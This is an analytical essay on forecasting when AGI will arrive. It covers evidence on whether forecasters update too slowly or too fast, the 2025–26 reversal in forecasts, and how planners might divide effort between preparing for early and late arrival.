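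That account also explains why dates could move later. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that time horizons depend on computing power and algorithms, and that researchers need computing power for the experiments that improve algorithms. If companies can't keep increasing their computing power at the same rate, progress in algorithms slows too. This slowdown depends on the model's assumption that AI doesn't speed up its own development through software alone. Forecasters who moved their dates earlier because of a trend should be ready to move them later if the cause of that trend weakens.

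### Evidence people expected but did not feel

Carlsmith describes how someone can know the relevant facts and still react too slowly. He knew that language models had been improving steadily with size and expected this to continue, but he was still surprised when he tried the new models of 2023. He had accepted the prediction in the abstract without feeling that it was real. He compares this to a young soldier who would agree that the trenches will be horrible, but who has to see them before he believes it.

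In another case, researchers put 25 AI characters into a simulated town, and the characters organised a Valentine's Day party. Carlsmith saw this and felt more inclined to think that we live in a simulation. Yet a year earlier he would have said that he would very likely see something like it, and a friend had predicted it to him. He learned almost nothing new from it, so it should hardly have changed his mind.

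He uses an example to show how large the error can be. Someone is 80% sure that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". She will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But GPT-6 seems remote, so she imagines that a scary GPT-6 would raise her estimate only to 20%, and she arrives at 18%. She could have known in advance that she would later raise her estimate by an average of 24 percentage points.

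The same could happen with timelines. A forecaster who expects AI to do a month's programming work by 2028 should already have asked what AGI date she would give after seeing it. If she hasn't, her date will probably move earlier when it happens, even though it happened when she expected.

A feeling at close range isn't always more accurate than a judgement made at a distance. Carlsmith's example is a nervous flyer, who will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane but shouldn't raise her estimate before she boards. He generally trusts his future self more, because he will have seen more of what happens by then. He also notes that people can react too little at close range, because a machine that was frightening in theory seems ordinary once it is on their laptop. His evidence is mainly his own experience, which shows that this kind of under-reaction can happen to a careful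 person, but not how common it is.

Laboratory experiments show that the direction of the error can depend on the question. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (*Econometrica*, July 2026), Fan, Liang and Peng told participants about an imaginary firm that was either good or bad. A good firm's share price grew by 100 a month on average and a bad firm's by 0, with random variation around both. After seeing one month's growth, participants estimated how likely the firm was to be good and, in a separate part of the experiment, predicted the next month's growth.

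The two answers should match. If the firm is 70% likely to be good, expected growth next month is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0, or 70. But in the working version of the study (2024), answers about the firm's type more often moved too little (61%) than too much (24%). Answers about next month's growth more often moved too much (54%) than too little (40%).

The gap came largely from shortcuts. When judging the firm's type, people left their starting estimate unchanged in 30% of their answers. When forecasting growth, they answered 100 or 0 in 20% of cases, as if they were certain which type of firm it was, and in another 12% they repeated the figure they had just seen. Showing people their own answer about the firm's type before they forecast growth made little difference, so the arithmetic was probably not the problem.

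An AGI forecast involves both kinds of judgement. Whether current methods can lead to AGI at all is a hidden fact, like the firm's type, and the experiment suggests people will update their beliefs about it too little. When they forecast what the next model will be able to do, they may update too much. The same forecaster could therefore be too slow to accept that AGI is near and still overreact to each new release. The comparison is loose, because participants knew the exact odds and saw only one piece of evidence, while nobody knows the odds for AGI.

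Groups may be less biased than their members. *Belief Bias Identification* (Gonzalez-Fernandez, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which people's biases differed widely but mostly cancelled out across the group. The exception was base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to what was known before the new evidence arrived. This neglect makes people update too far, so it doesn't help explain why a group would update too slowly.

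### Small steps by good forecasters

Good forecasters also change their minds in small steps, which an outsider can mistake for under-reaction. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues studied a four-year forecasting tournament on world politics. Participants could revise their forecasts as often as they liked until each question closed. The main analysis covers 515 forecasters and 481 questions. It uses a squared-error score from 0 to 2, where lower is better.

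Forecasters who made frequent small changes scored 0.292, while those who made infrequent large ones scored 0.432. Superforecasters, the top 2% in each season, later made 5.1 forecasts per question and changed their probability by 11 percentage points at a time. People in the main group made two forecasts per question and changed them by 20 points.

People who made small changes did well mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed little correction, so their success doesn't mean that a forecaster would improve by making smaller changes. Those who revised frequently started out no better than anyone else but became more accurate over time.

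To test whether people changed their forecasts too little, the researchers recalculated everyone's final forecasts with each change made larger or smaller. Making all changes 20% to 30% larger improved the average score by 0.3%, and making them 30% smaller worsened it by up to 4%. About 65% of the forecasters would have done better with larger changes and 25% with smaller ones, so there was some under-reaction, but correcting it would hardly have improved the average score.

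When the researchers used Augenblick and Rabin's comparison of movement and uncertainty, they found that most forecasters' probabilities moved too much. The two results are compatible because a forecaster can move her estimate up and down too often in response to unimportant news, and still not move it far enough in response to important news.

These questions stayed open for a median of 81 days, and Atanasov and colleagues warn that the results may not apply in fields where large sudden changes are common, which may include AI. Still, the study is a reason not to treat small revisions as a fault in themselves. The AI Futures Project revises its dates every few months, and we expect a good forecaster's revisions at that interval to be fairly small.

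### Deference and incentives

AI forecasters read and talk to one another, and often give weight to other people's dates. This is sensible if those people know something they don't, but it goes wrong when everyone is responding to the same evidence and counts it again each time someone else changes their forecast.

Suppose five people each give a 20% chance of AGI by 2035, or odds of 1 to 4. A new model comes out that justifies doubling those odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. If one of the five also treats each of the other four people's reactions as equally strong, independent evidence, she doubles the odds five times, to 32 to 4, or 89%. Atanasov and colleagues note that chains of influence like this can make a group over-react even if no individual over-reacts to the news itself.

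Deference can also slow a group's updating. If everyone gives half the weight to her own reading of the evidence and half to last year's average, the average will take years to reach the date each would have chosen alone. We therefore can't infer from copying which way the forecasts are wrong.

Forecasters copy one another only to a limited extent. In the dialogue *AI Timelines*, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil, who had each spent at least hundreds of hours on the question, gave their medians for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo said 4 years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40. People who mostly copied one another could not have stayed so far apart. Erdil has since moved his date to 2045, which has narrowed the gap. He may have deferred to the others, but we would also expect this change if progress has been closer to Kokotajlo's prediction.

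People may also hesitate to change their minds in public. Carlsmith thinks that embarrassment, status and loyalty to a group hold people back more than any wish to be consistent with their old probabilities. This would delay revisions in both directions, by sceptics who have mocked early dates for years and by people known for predicting AGI soon.

The heads of AI companies have a financial reason to give early dates, which help them attract investors and staff. This incentive would explain why their dates moved earlier only if it had become stronger, because a constant incentive makes dates consistently too early without shifting them over time.

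Company leaders' incentive to predict early dates may have become stronger as their companies needed more money. But academics in the AI Impacts surveys and anonymous users on Metaculus also moved their dates earlier, and most of them gain nothing from doing so. Company leaders could still have influenced them indirectly, because outsiders reasonably assume that insiders have seen unreleased systems. Nobody has measured the size of that influence.

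### What the reversal of 2025 rules out

Most of the forecasters who changed their dates in 2025 moved them later, then moved them earlier again in early 2026. This pattern is the best available test of the explanations, because not all of them can explain it.

Incentives may make company leaders' forecasts too early, but they don't explain why the forecasts changed. According to Epoch AI, AI companies in 2025 were building data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars, about as much as the company's annual revenue. Their need for investors was almost certainly no smaller than before. Yet Amodei, who runs one of these companies, was among the forecasters who moved their dates later.

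The error in Biological Anchors doesn't explain the reversal either. Crox's corrections, published in 2025, pointed to a much earlier date, but most forecasters moved their estimates to later dates that year. They either had already allowed for faster algorithmic progress or were relying on other evidence.

A forecast should move when progress differs from what the forecaster expected, so fast progress doesn't always move it earlier. Epoch AI's index rose quickly throughout 2025, but some people had expected even more. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes somewhat less improvement on long programming tasks than its author had expected. The results looked to him like a single jump when OpenAI released o3, followed by progress at closer to the usual rate. He predicted that METR's time horizon would double about every 170 days over the next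 two years. Forecasters moved their dates later after the disappointing results, then earlier again when later systems did better than he had predicted.

The reversal is evidence against under-reaction, but how strong it is depends on the type of under-reaction. A forecaster might respond too weakly to all news, so that each revision tends to be followed by another in the same direction. Or, as Carlsmith describes, she might keep failing to imagine better AI until she sees it, so that her dates tend to move earlier whichever way they last moved.

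Suppose a forecaster of either type has a 75% chance of moving in the direction we would expect from her bias, while a sound forecaster is equally likely to move either way. Because forecasters share their news, we can treat them as one person who moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. Both moves go against the bias of someone who responds weakly to all news, so their combined chance is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. For the person Carlsmith describes, the chance is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%. For a sound forecaster it is 25%. If we began with a 50% suspicion of weak responses to all news, we should lower it to 20%, but we should lower a 50% suspicion of Carlsmith's kind of bias only to 43%. The percentages are invented, but any similar choice would also lower the suspicion of Carlsmith's kind of bias much less.

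The people who reversed direction were also mostly specialists who follow AI closely and publish their reasoning, so they are the least likely to be surprised by a system that arrived on schedule. Researchers in other parts of machine learning, and panels whose members have many other interests, are more likely to make the mistake Carlsmith describes. In late 2025, the LEAP panel was still forecasting test scores that were too low. The latest AI Impacts survey predates the reversal, so it can't settle the matter, but for now under-reaction is a more plausible explanation for changes in broad surveys than for changes in the forecasts of people like Kokotajlo and Lifland.

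## Whether to shift a forecast in advance

A planner who thinks that forecasters have been slow may want to correct their dates herself. The usual argument is that if she expects to shorten her timeline later, she should shorten it now. It depends on four premises:

1. Past revisions went in the same direction more often than chance would explain.
2. Whatever caused those revisions is still at work.
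3. Today's forecast does not already allow for that cause.
4. The planner can estimate how much further the forecast has to move.

If all four are true, she can predict the average of her future revisions, so the expectation rule requires her to shift her forecast. If any is false, she either has no reason to shift or can't tell how far to shift.

### Testing the premises

Chance can explain a lot of movement in one direction. As Lewis argued, a lopsided forecast can move the same way for months without any mistake, and forecasters who react to the same news will move together. Economic forecasters seem to have less news in common than AI forecasters do. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, studied two American surveys with about 40 forecasters each. For every quantity, in most quarters fewer than 80% of the forecasters revised in the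 same direction. In FutureSearch's comparison of AI forecasters, everyone who revised in early 2026 moved earlier.

But lopsidedness only weakly explains why a median moves. Forecasters in 2022 also gave low odds to several test results that AI systems soon achieved. So up to the end of 2024, broad groups plausibly moved their forecasts earlier more often than chance would explain. This is much less plausible for specialists since then, because most of those who revised their forecasts in 2025 moved them later, and most of those who did so in 2026 moved them earlier.

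A cause can also stop affecting forecasts, as a wrong growth rate does once the modeller corrects it. Even forecasting habits change. Frydman and Stillwagon (2021), in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, examined 24 professional forecasters of American inflation, each with more than 50 forecasts, and found that the relation between a forecaster's revisions and her later errors shifted over time. The article *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* reports similar instability in data up to 2021.

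Forecasters also seem to react faster to large, obvious events. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010) found that average economic forecasts were less sluggish during recessions and not noticeably sluggish just after the September 11 attacks. If ChatGPT was a comparable shock for AI researchers, a correction estimated from quieter years would have been too large in 2023.

But some causes last. Interest rates fell for decades, and Bordalo and colleagues note that forecasters adjusted only partially to the trend. The forecasters' average prediction for the ten-year government bond rate was almost half a percentage point too high. Carlsmith failed to imagine better AI until he saw it, and that failure could also last, because there will always be a next system to imagine.

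Today's AI forecasts may already allow for past slowness, because forecasters have seen the charts of dates moving earlier and some may have moved their own dates in response. A planner who shifts those dates again would count the same correction twice. But interest-rate forecasters had also seen their own trend, and they still didn't allow for all of it. Seeing one another's forecasts isn't enough either. Members of the panel that Dovern and colleagues studied could probably see their competitors' forecasts from the previous month, and the panel's average forecast was still slow to adjust.

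If a forecaster explains her reasoning, a planner can check whether she has already adjusted her forecast. The planner can't do this for a survey median, which may combine answers from people who have adjusted and people who haven't.

### Regressing errors on revisions

The standard way to estimate the size of a correction comes from Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*. They compare each forecast's error with the revision that led to it:

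outcome − forecast = c + β × (forecast − previous forecast) + noise

The constant c captures errors that are always in the same direction. The coefficient β shows whether the latest revision predicts the error, and is zero if it doesn't. If β is positive, outcomes tend to lie further in the direction of the revision, so the forecasters under-reacted. If β is negative, outcomes tend to fall back towards the previous forecast, so they over-reacted.

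Suppose a group moves its AGI forecast from 2044 to 2040, a revision of −4 years. If c is zero and β is 0.5, the expected error is 0.5 × (−4) = −2 years, so the corrected date is 2038, two years before the new forecast. If β were −0.5, the corrected date would be 2042.

One model that would produce a positive β assumes that, in each period, a share λ of forecasters learns nothing new and the rest learn everything. The group's average then moves only a fraction 1 − λ of the way to the right answer. A fraction λ of the journey remains, so

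β = λ / (1 − λ)

A β of 0.5 means that a third of the group hasn't yet heard the news. In the example, the news justified moving the forecast six years earlier, from 2044 to 2038. Two-thirds of the group heard it, so the average has moved four years and has two more to move.

In the 2010 working paper, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated β at 1.23 for average forecasts of American inflation between 1969 and 2010. In their model, this means that forecasters update every six to seven months. The standard error was 0.50, so the 95% range for β is about 0.25 to 2.2. For a four-year revision, that range would imply a further shift of anywhere from one year to nearly nine, even though the estimate uses four decades of data.

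A positive β could reflect concern for reputation rather than missing information. Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that forecasters who know the right answer but dislike revising their forecasts in public would produce the same equation. They think this is unlikely to explain their inflation results, because consumers' expectations show a similar pattern and consumers have no reputation to protect. It could matter more for people known for a particular AGI date.

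### When a group under-reacts and its members over-react

Bordalo and colleagues ran the regression on 22 series of forecasts, including those for GDP, unemployment and interest rates. When they used the group's average forecast, β was positive in 17 of the series, which indicates that the average had moved too little. When they used individuals' forecasts, β was negative in 14, which indicates that individuals had typically moved too far. For nominal GDP growth, β was 0.56 for the group average and −0.22 for individuals.

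Individual forecasters can over-react to news while their median moves too little, if they have different information. Imagine four forecasters who all start at 2040. Each learns a separate fact that justifies moving the date by two years, earlier or later, but each over-reacts and moves it by three. If all four facts point to an earlier date, everyone moves to 2037. Together, the facts justify moving eight years, to 2032, so the group's median is five years too late.

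A planner who uses a community median therefore shouldn't apply the group's correction to any one member. Moving each of these four people's dates earlier because the group updates too slowly would help only when their facts happened to agree. On average it would make their dates worse, because each person has already moved their date too far.

The example also assumes that each forecaster knows facts the others don't. If all four read about the same new model, and it justifies moving two years, they all move three and the median moves too far, to 2037 instead of 2038. AI forecasters get much of their news from the same model releases and METR charts, so the median of a group of specialists may need no correction, or may need to be moved later. The median of a broad survey is more likely to lag, because many respondents work on other problems and hear about language models at different times.

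When the delay comes from forecasters who haven't revisited the question lately, taking the median of only those who have updated in the past few months works better than a regression. If that median is much earlier than the full median, the planner has direct evidence of delay, although people who update often may differ in other ways.

Economists still disagree about whether individual forecasters under-react to new information. Fuhrer found that both professionals and consumers significantly under-react. Bordalo and colleagues also found under-reaction in forecasts of unemployment and short-term interest rates. We therefore can't assume the sign of β for AGI forecasts and have to determine it from evidence about those forecasts.

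### Corrections made without hindsight

A coefficient estimated from a complete record uses outcomes that nobody knew when the forecasts were made. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, asked whether the regression could have improved forecasts in real time. At each date, they estimated β from past data only, used it to correct the group's average forecast, and compared the squared errors with and without the correction.

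The correction made forecasts worse for nine of the 12 economic quantities tested, and it raised squared errors for unemployment by 25%. When the pandemic began in 2020, forecasters cut their forecasts of GDP, and the correction for under-reaction cut them further. The economy then recovered faster than even the uncorrected forecasts implied.

The correction reduced squared errors in interest rate forecasts by up to 21%. A simpler rule, which corrects for the average past error and ignores revisions, reduced them by almost 30% for ten-year government bonds. Eva and Winkler attribute these gains to the long decline in rates, which forecasters kept underestimating. But the simpler rule made forecasts worse for 11 of the 12 economic quantities.

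A planner who shifts her AGI date in advance is betting that AI forecasts are like interest rate forecasts, which missed in the same direction for decades, and unlike GDP forecasts in 2020. Before 2025 this would have looked like a good bet. Even if she is right, the gain is modest. A 21% fall in squared errors reduces the typical error by about 11%, so a forecast that is usually wrong by ten years would be wrong by about nine.

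### Milestones as a substitute

Nobody can run the regression on AGI itself, because its dependent variable can't be calculated without an outcome. Even after AGI arrives, there will be only one outcome, shared by every forecast. Nordhaus's test doesn't require an outcome, but the AI surveys have too few revisions for it.

The best substitute is a set of resolved milestones, such as test scores, for which the same people made at least two forecasts before the outcome was known. Each milestone gives one revision and one error, and β is the slope of the line fitted to these pairs.

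The 2025 survey provides a rough example. Its FrontierMath forecasts were about 30% too low before OpenAI announced o3 and about 10% too high afterwards. If we treat the two sets of forecasters as one group, the group raised its forecast by 40% of the final score and overshot by 10%. This gives a β of −0.25, which suggests over-reaction. But this is a single milestone, and different people answered before and after the announcement.

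Even a larger collection of 16 independent milestones, matching the number of quantities Metaculus users had forecast, would give a very imprecise answer. Coibion and Gorodnichenko got a standard error of 0.50 from about 165 quarters of inflation data. If the AI data were equally noisy, a tenth as many observations would make the standard error about three times as large, or 1.6. An estimated β of 0.5 would then have a 95% range from −2.6 to 3.6. After a four-year revision, the correction could range from ten years later to fourteen years earlier.

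Real milestones would do worse because most of them depend on progress in the same few AI systems, so they are not independent. Milestones measured by arrival date also over-represent early arrivals. Test scores measured on a fixed date avoid this problem, but even with a precise β for those scores, the planner would not know how far to move an AGI date.

### What extrapolation would have given in early 2025

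The investment firm ARK Invest (2024) extrapolated the trend anyway. In a slide from January 2024, it showed the expected wait for AGI on Metaculus falling from 80 years to eight. It then extended the chart with two lines, one assuming the forecast was now well tuned and one labelled "if forecast error continues".

A planner in early 2025 could have done the same with Metaculus's latest median, 2031. Extending the trend in a straight line wouldn't have helped her. Over four or five years, the median had moved about 39 years earlier, so another year at that pace would have put AGI in about 2022, which had already passed.

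Assuming a constant percentage decline gives a more sensible answer. The wait had fallen from about 50 years to about six and a half, or by a little over a third each year. At that rate it would have been about three years by July 2026, which puts the median in the second half of 2029. The actual median that month was October 2032. Her prediction would have been three years too early, and Metaculus users had moved their forecasts later.

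Extrapolation would have worked for the AI Impacts survey, but with a lot of luck. The latest published median was 2047, 13 years earlier than the one before. The slope of 0.37 that Dovern and colleagues found for advanced economies predicts a further move of about five years, to 2042. Researchers had given exactly that answer in December 2024. But after the one-year move between 2016 and 2022, the same rule would have predicted a further move of about four months, and the median then moved 13 years.

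These comparisons only test whether the planner could have predicted other people's forecasts. If AGI arrives in 2029, her extrapolation from Metaculus will have been right even though its users moved their forecasts later.

### Shifting, widening or changing the plan

A planner who suspects that a forecast is too late can shift its median, widen its range, or leave it alone and choose a plan that depends less on it. The table compares shifting and widening for a forecast with a median ten years away, assuming a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates.

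| Forecast | Median wait | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 5 years | Chance of more than 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 years | 10% | 23% | 23% |
| Shifted | 8 years | 15% | 31% | 16% |
| Widened | 10 years | 19% | 31% | 31% |

Shifting the forecast earlier and widening its range both raise the chance of arrival within five years from 23% to 31%. They differ mainly in the chance of a long wait, which falls to 16% with the shift and rises to 31% with the wider range. Someone who only needs to know how likely arrival is within five years could therefore use either. The choice matters much more for a research programme that needs twenty years, because shifting makes it look less worthwhile and widening makes it look more worthwhile.

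The one-sided errors on AI test scores in 2022 are a reason to shift the forecast, but the two-sided errors on the Metaculus quantities and the reversals since 2025 are reasons to widen its range instead. Uncertainty about the correction is another reason to widen the range. If the planner can't tell whether β is 0.5 or −0.25, the corrected date after a four-year revision could be two years earlier or one year later.

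If she does shift a forecast, she should shift it by less than her estimate of the bias. Suppose she thinks the forecast may be two years too late. If she is right, a two-year shift reduces the average squared error by 4, and a one-year shift still reduces it by 3. If the forecast has no bias, the two-year shift increases it by 4, but the one-year shift increases it by only 1.

The shift is even smaller if she averages over the possible values of β. If she thinks β has a 30% chance of being 0.5, a 50% chance of being zero and a 20% chance of being −0.25, the average is 0.1. A four-year revision then justifies a further shift of about five months. These probabilities are invented, but any chance of over-reaction weakens the case for an earlier date.

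Often she doesn't need to settle the matter. She can plan for the published date, then for dates two years earlier and two years later. If she would start the same projects in all three cases, the correction doesn't change her plan. If one project is worth starting only if the later date is right, she can look for a cheaper version that would produce results sooner, or fund the first stage and decide on the rest when she knows more.

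Leaving the published forecast alone also prevents several people from correcting it for the same bias. If a forecaster, a planner and a funder each move the date two years earlier to allow for slow updating, the funder's date ends up six years earlier than the original, even though the case for moving it two years was weak. I would not shift specialists' forecasts, and would allow for error in the plan instead. Shifting a broad survey median by a year or two is defensible if the planner also widens the range and states the original date alongside her own.

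## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

A planner who has a timeline forecast still has to choose between projects. She can divide the future into periods in which AI might arrive, work out what a project would achieve in each, and add up the results:

value = p₁ × L₁ × f₁ + p₂ × L₂ × f₂ + …

For each period, p is the probability that AI arrives then, f is the chance that the planner finishes the work in time, and L, or leverage, is how much the finished work would improve the outcome if AI arrived then. A forecast gives only p. Two planners with the same forecast can choose opposite projects because they disagree about L, and much of the argument about early and late arrival is about L.

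### Ord's case for a broad distribution

In *Broad Timelines* (Effective Altruism Forum, March 2026), Ord argues that planners should spread their probability over a wide range of dates instead of joining an early or a late camp. Well-informed people from several fields disagree by decades. Anyone with a narrow range has to believe that almost everyone outside it is wrong, although in a disagreement between equals the other person is right about half the time. Individual forecasters also give wide ranges, including Kokotajlo, whom many people associate with early dates. Ord's own 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred.

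Only some of this disagreement comes from people forecasting different thresholds. Kokotajlo and Erdil were decades apart on the same question about remote jobs, with Cotra in between. Ord thinks averaging their three distributions is a reasonable choice for a planner.

Ord warns against two ways of misusing the uncertainty about when AI will arrive. A minister who hears that experts disagree may pick whichever date suits him or wait for them to agree. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until AI is nearly here, when only crude measures will be left.

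Ord would put more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone justifies, because the world is least prepared for it. He thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge too little against early arrival. People who already work on AI risk may be betting on it rather than just hedging, though he isn't sure, because nobody has a full list of their projects.

If AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects much the same companies and politicians to be in charge as today. By 2035, a crash may have wiped out the leading AI companies, China may have invaded Taiwan, and mass unemployment may have made strict regulation popular. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist nine years before he wrote. A plan built around one company or one administration will therefore have less effect if AI arrives late. Ord adds that people should be slower to compromise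 their principles to please whoever is in power now.

Late arrival also leaves time for work that takes years to produce results, such as founding a research field, finishing a PhD or rising through a government department. In 2009 Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord reckons that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. His example shows how much such work can achieve, but not how often it succeeds, because he doesn't count other people's organisations that failed.

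### The book and the biased forecast

Ord's main example is a book. He allows about five years for it to have a real effect, including a year or more after publication. He sees a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within those five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have if AI were certain to come later. In the formula, f is zero for the first five years and one afterwards, and L is constant.

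If his forecast is biased and the true chance of early arrival is 35%, the book's expected value is only 65% of its full value. This matters if he could instead do a quicker project that is worth 70% of the book's full value and that he would almost certainly finish in time. The book is the better choice when the chance of early arrival is 20%, by 80 to 70, but the quicker project is better at 35%, by 70 to 65. The two are equal at 30%.

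An error of this size is quite possible. In the lognormal example above, moving the median from ten years away to eight raised the chance of arrival within five years from 23% to 31%. But the error changes the decision only if the alternative is worth 65% to 80% as much as the book. With or without the error, Ord should write the book if the alternative is worth less than that, and choose the alternative if it is worth more.

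In Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord similarly argues that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value to early arrival and still be the right choice if it would otherwise achieve 10 or 100 times as much as the alternative. In the essay, he guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after they account for AI.

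The 80% figure also depends on work having the same leverage whether AI arrives early or late. If work has 1.7 times as much leverage when AI arrives within five years, the quicker project is worth 0.7 × (0.2 × 1.7 + 0.8), or about 0.8, which matches the book even at Ord's 20% chance of early arrival. A moderate difference in leverage therefore affects the decision as much as raising that chance from 20% to 30%.

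### Whether early arrival has more leverage

In the top comment on Ord's essay, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agrees that the distribution should be wide but thinks most people should still work on early arrival. He argues that if AI arrives early, fewer people will have worked on the problem, the world will have changed less and so be easier to plan for, and there will be more danger to prevent. He also thinks people reason better about things that feel close. He gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five.

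Greenblatt's threshold is probably easier to reach than Ord's, so the two forecasts are closer than they look. Ord also accepts that work on early arrival is more concrete and more neglected. He and Greenblatt disagree mainly about how much these advantages should count against slower work with a large payoff.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, tried to quantify how the value of safety work for AI arriving within 20 years compares with that of work for AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it grows with the logarithm of the total work. One more year of work then adds to that chance in proportion to 1/x, where x is the total work the problem will receive. If late arrival gives people time to do ten times as much work, an extra year of work is worth a tenth as much.

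He collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early arrival to chance of late arrival | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, early to late | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work the problem will receive, late to early | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work done so far, late to early | 3 | 1 to 10 |

Multiplying the first three medians gives 3.3, which makes work on early arrival about three times as valuable as work on late arrival. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that research attracts more research, so raising the total by 1% today keeps it 1% higher from then on. The relevant quantity is then the work done so far. The result is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on late arrival about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the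 two models.

The estimates were also very uncertain. The first model gives 0.12 using the lowest figure for every ratio and 153 using the highest.

Forecasts have moved since then. If we keep the other medians and consider only arrival within 70 years, the first model favours work on early arrival when the probability of early arrival is above about 6%, and the second when it is above 25%. In 2015 the median estimate was 18%, between the two thresholds. Ord now gives a 20% chance within five years and 50% by 2038, so both models would probably favour work on arrival within 20 years. But people have since done a lot of work on early arrival. If they have now done as much on early arrival as on late, the second model's threshold rises to 50%.

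The logarithm also suggests how a whole community should divide its effort. Suppose it will do 500 researcher-years of work in the next five years, and there is a 20% chance that AI arrives at the end of them. If AI arrives later, other people will add 1,500 researcher-years. Let e be the amount aimed at early arrival. The best division makes an extra year equally valuable on both sides:

0.2 / e = 0.8 / (2,000 − e)

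The solution is e = 400, so 80% of today's work should go to early arrival, even though it has only a 20% chance. If the chance were 35%, all of today's work should go to it. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the stakes are equal in both cases and that work on one doesn't help with the other. Still, the example shows that a community can put most of its effort into early arrival without being overconfident about the date.

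Growth, however, favours putting more effort into late arrival. If a year spent recruiting and training people for late arrival produces three years of work by the time AI comes, the best share of effort for early arrival falls from 80% to 40%. This is the strongest reason for Ord's emphasis on building fields and organisations.

Ord had made the case for growth in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He argued that people see the distant future poorly, so someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may discover that it was the wrong one, or that others would have done the work anyway. He thought research on a specific risk could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work on growth or on choosing a better direction could be worth ten times as much if done early. One exception was research with many stages that have to be done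 in order.

In 2014, he recommended more work on growth and direction over the next decade, then more direct research. A survey then put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040, and he expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. That decade has ended, and his median is now 12 years away. His argument therefore supports direct research more strongly today than it did in 2014. Nearsightedness now favours work on early arrival, because people can see that case most clearly.

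### What the work is meant to save

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, disputes the argument from danger. Suppose a project lowers the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity. The project's value is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. People who favour preparing for early arrival usually consider only the reduction in risk.

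MacAskill and Taylor compare full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For each date, they each estimate the chances that a handful of people don't seize all power, that the world avoids other catastrophes, that enough of the people in charge have good values, and that society doesn't settle on bad ideas or fail to compromise. They multiply the four chances to get the value of the future. Taylor's result is 29% higher for 2035 than for 2027, and MacAskill's is 54% higher. The main reason is that a sudden jump in AI in 2027 would make it easier for a small group to seize power.

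By 2045 the value falls again, largely because they expect China to have more influence and think power would be more concentrated there. They estimate that the value for 2035 is 55% to 90% higher than for 2045. The upper figure seems too high, because Taylor's four published estimates for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, but she uses 0.14. Using 0.16 would lower the upper figure to about 75%.

MacAskill's and Taylor's estimates of the value itself differ by a factor of about four or five for both 2027 and 2035, mostly because MacAskill is much more doubtful that people in charge will have good enough values. The comparison between dates is less sensitive to this disagreement. But they warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked 2027 first.

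On their figures, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point if AI comes in 2035 should prefer to prepare for AI coming in 2027 only if she could cut the risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in that case. They think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start today probably could, and most funders probably couldn't.

Cotton-Barratt's rule helps to explain the difference. MacAskill and Taylor report that the effective altruism community, which supports much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate the field would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027, and one more researcher would make only a half to a sixth as much difference. That reduction outweighs the benefit of a future worth 1.3 to 1.5 times as much. A funder whose money grows as fast as the field keeps the same share of it, so crowding doesn't reduce her impact and the more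 valuable future favors late arrival.

For projects that improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively favour focusing on AI arriving in 2045. These projects matter only if there is no takeover, and they expect takeover to be less likely if AI arrives late, because society will have had more time to prepare. Greenblatt finds this the most persuasive argument against his own view, but he doubts that such work should take up a large share of total effort or that it has more leverage later.

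### What carries over

A planner who prepares for the wrong arrival date loses less if her work is also useful for other dates. Greenblatt thinks work aimed at early arrival usually still helps if AI arrives late, and that the reverse is less often true. Someone who learns to monitor today's AI systems will still have those skills in 2040, even if the systems have changed. MacAskill and Taylor also expect research aimed at early arrival to build a community that can move on to other problems.

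Some work that would help if AI arrives late can't wait until early arrival is ruled out, because it takes many years to pay off. Examples include teaching school pupils about AI risk, supporting candidates for junior political office, and building up AI safety research in China. If everyone works on early arrival until it fails to happen, these projects will start years late.

Some work to prepare for early arrival could also do harm later. A reader of Greenblatt's comment pointed to Anthropic, which builds advanced AI partly because it thinks others will soon do so anyway. If the technology was not close, that decision may have helped bring it closer.

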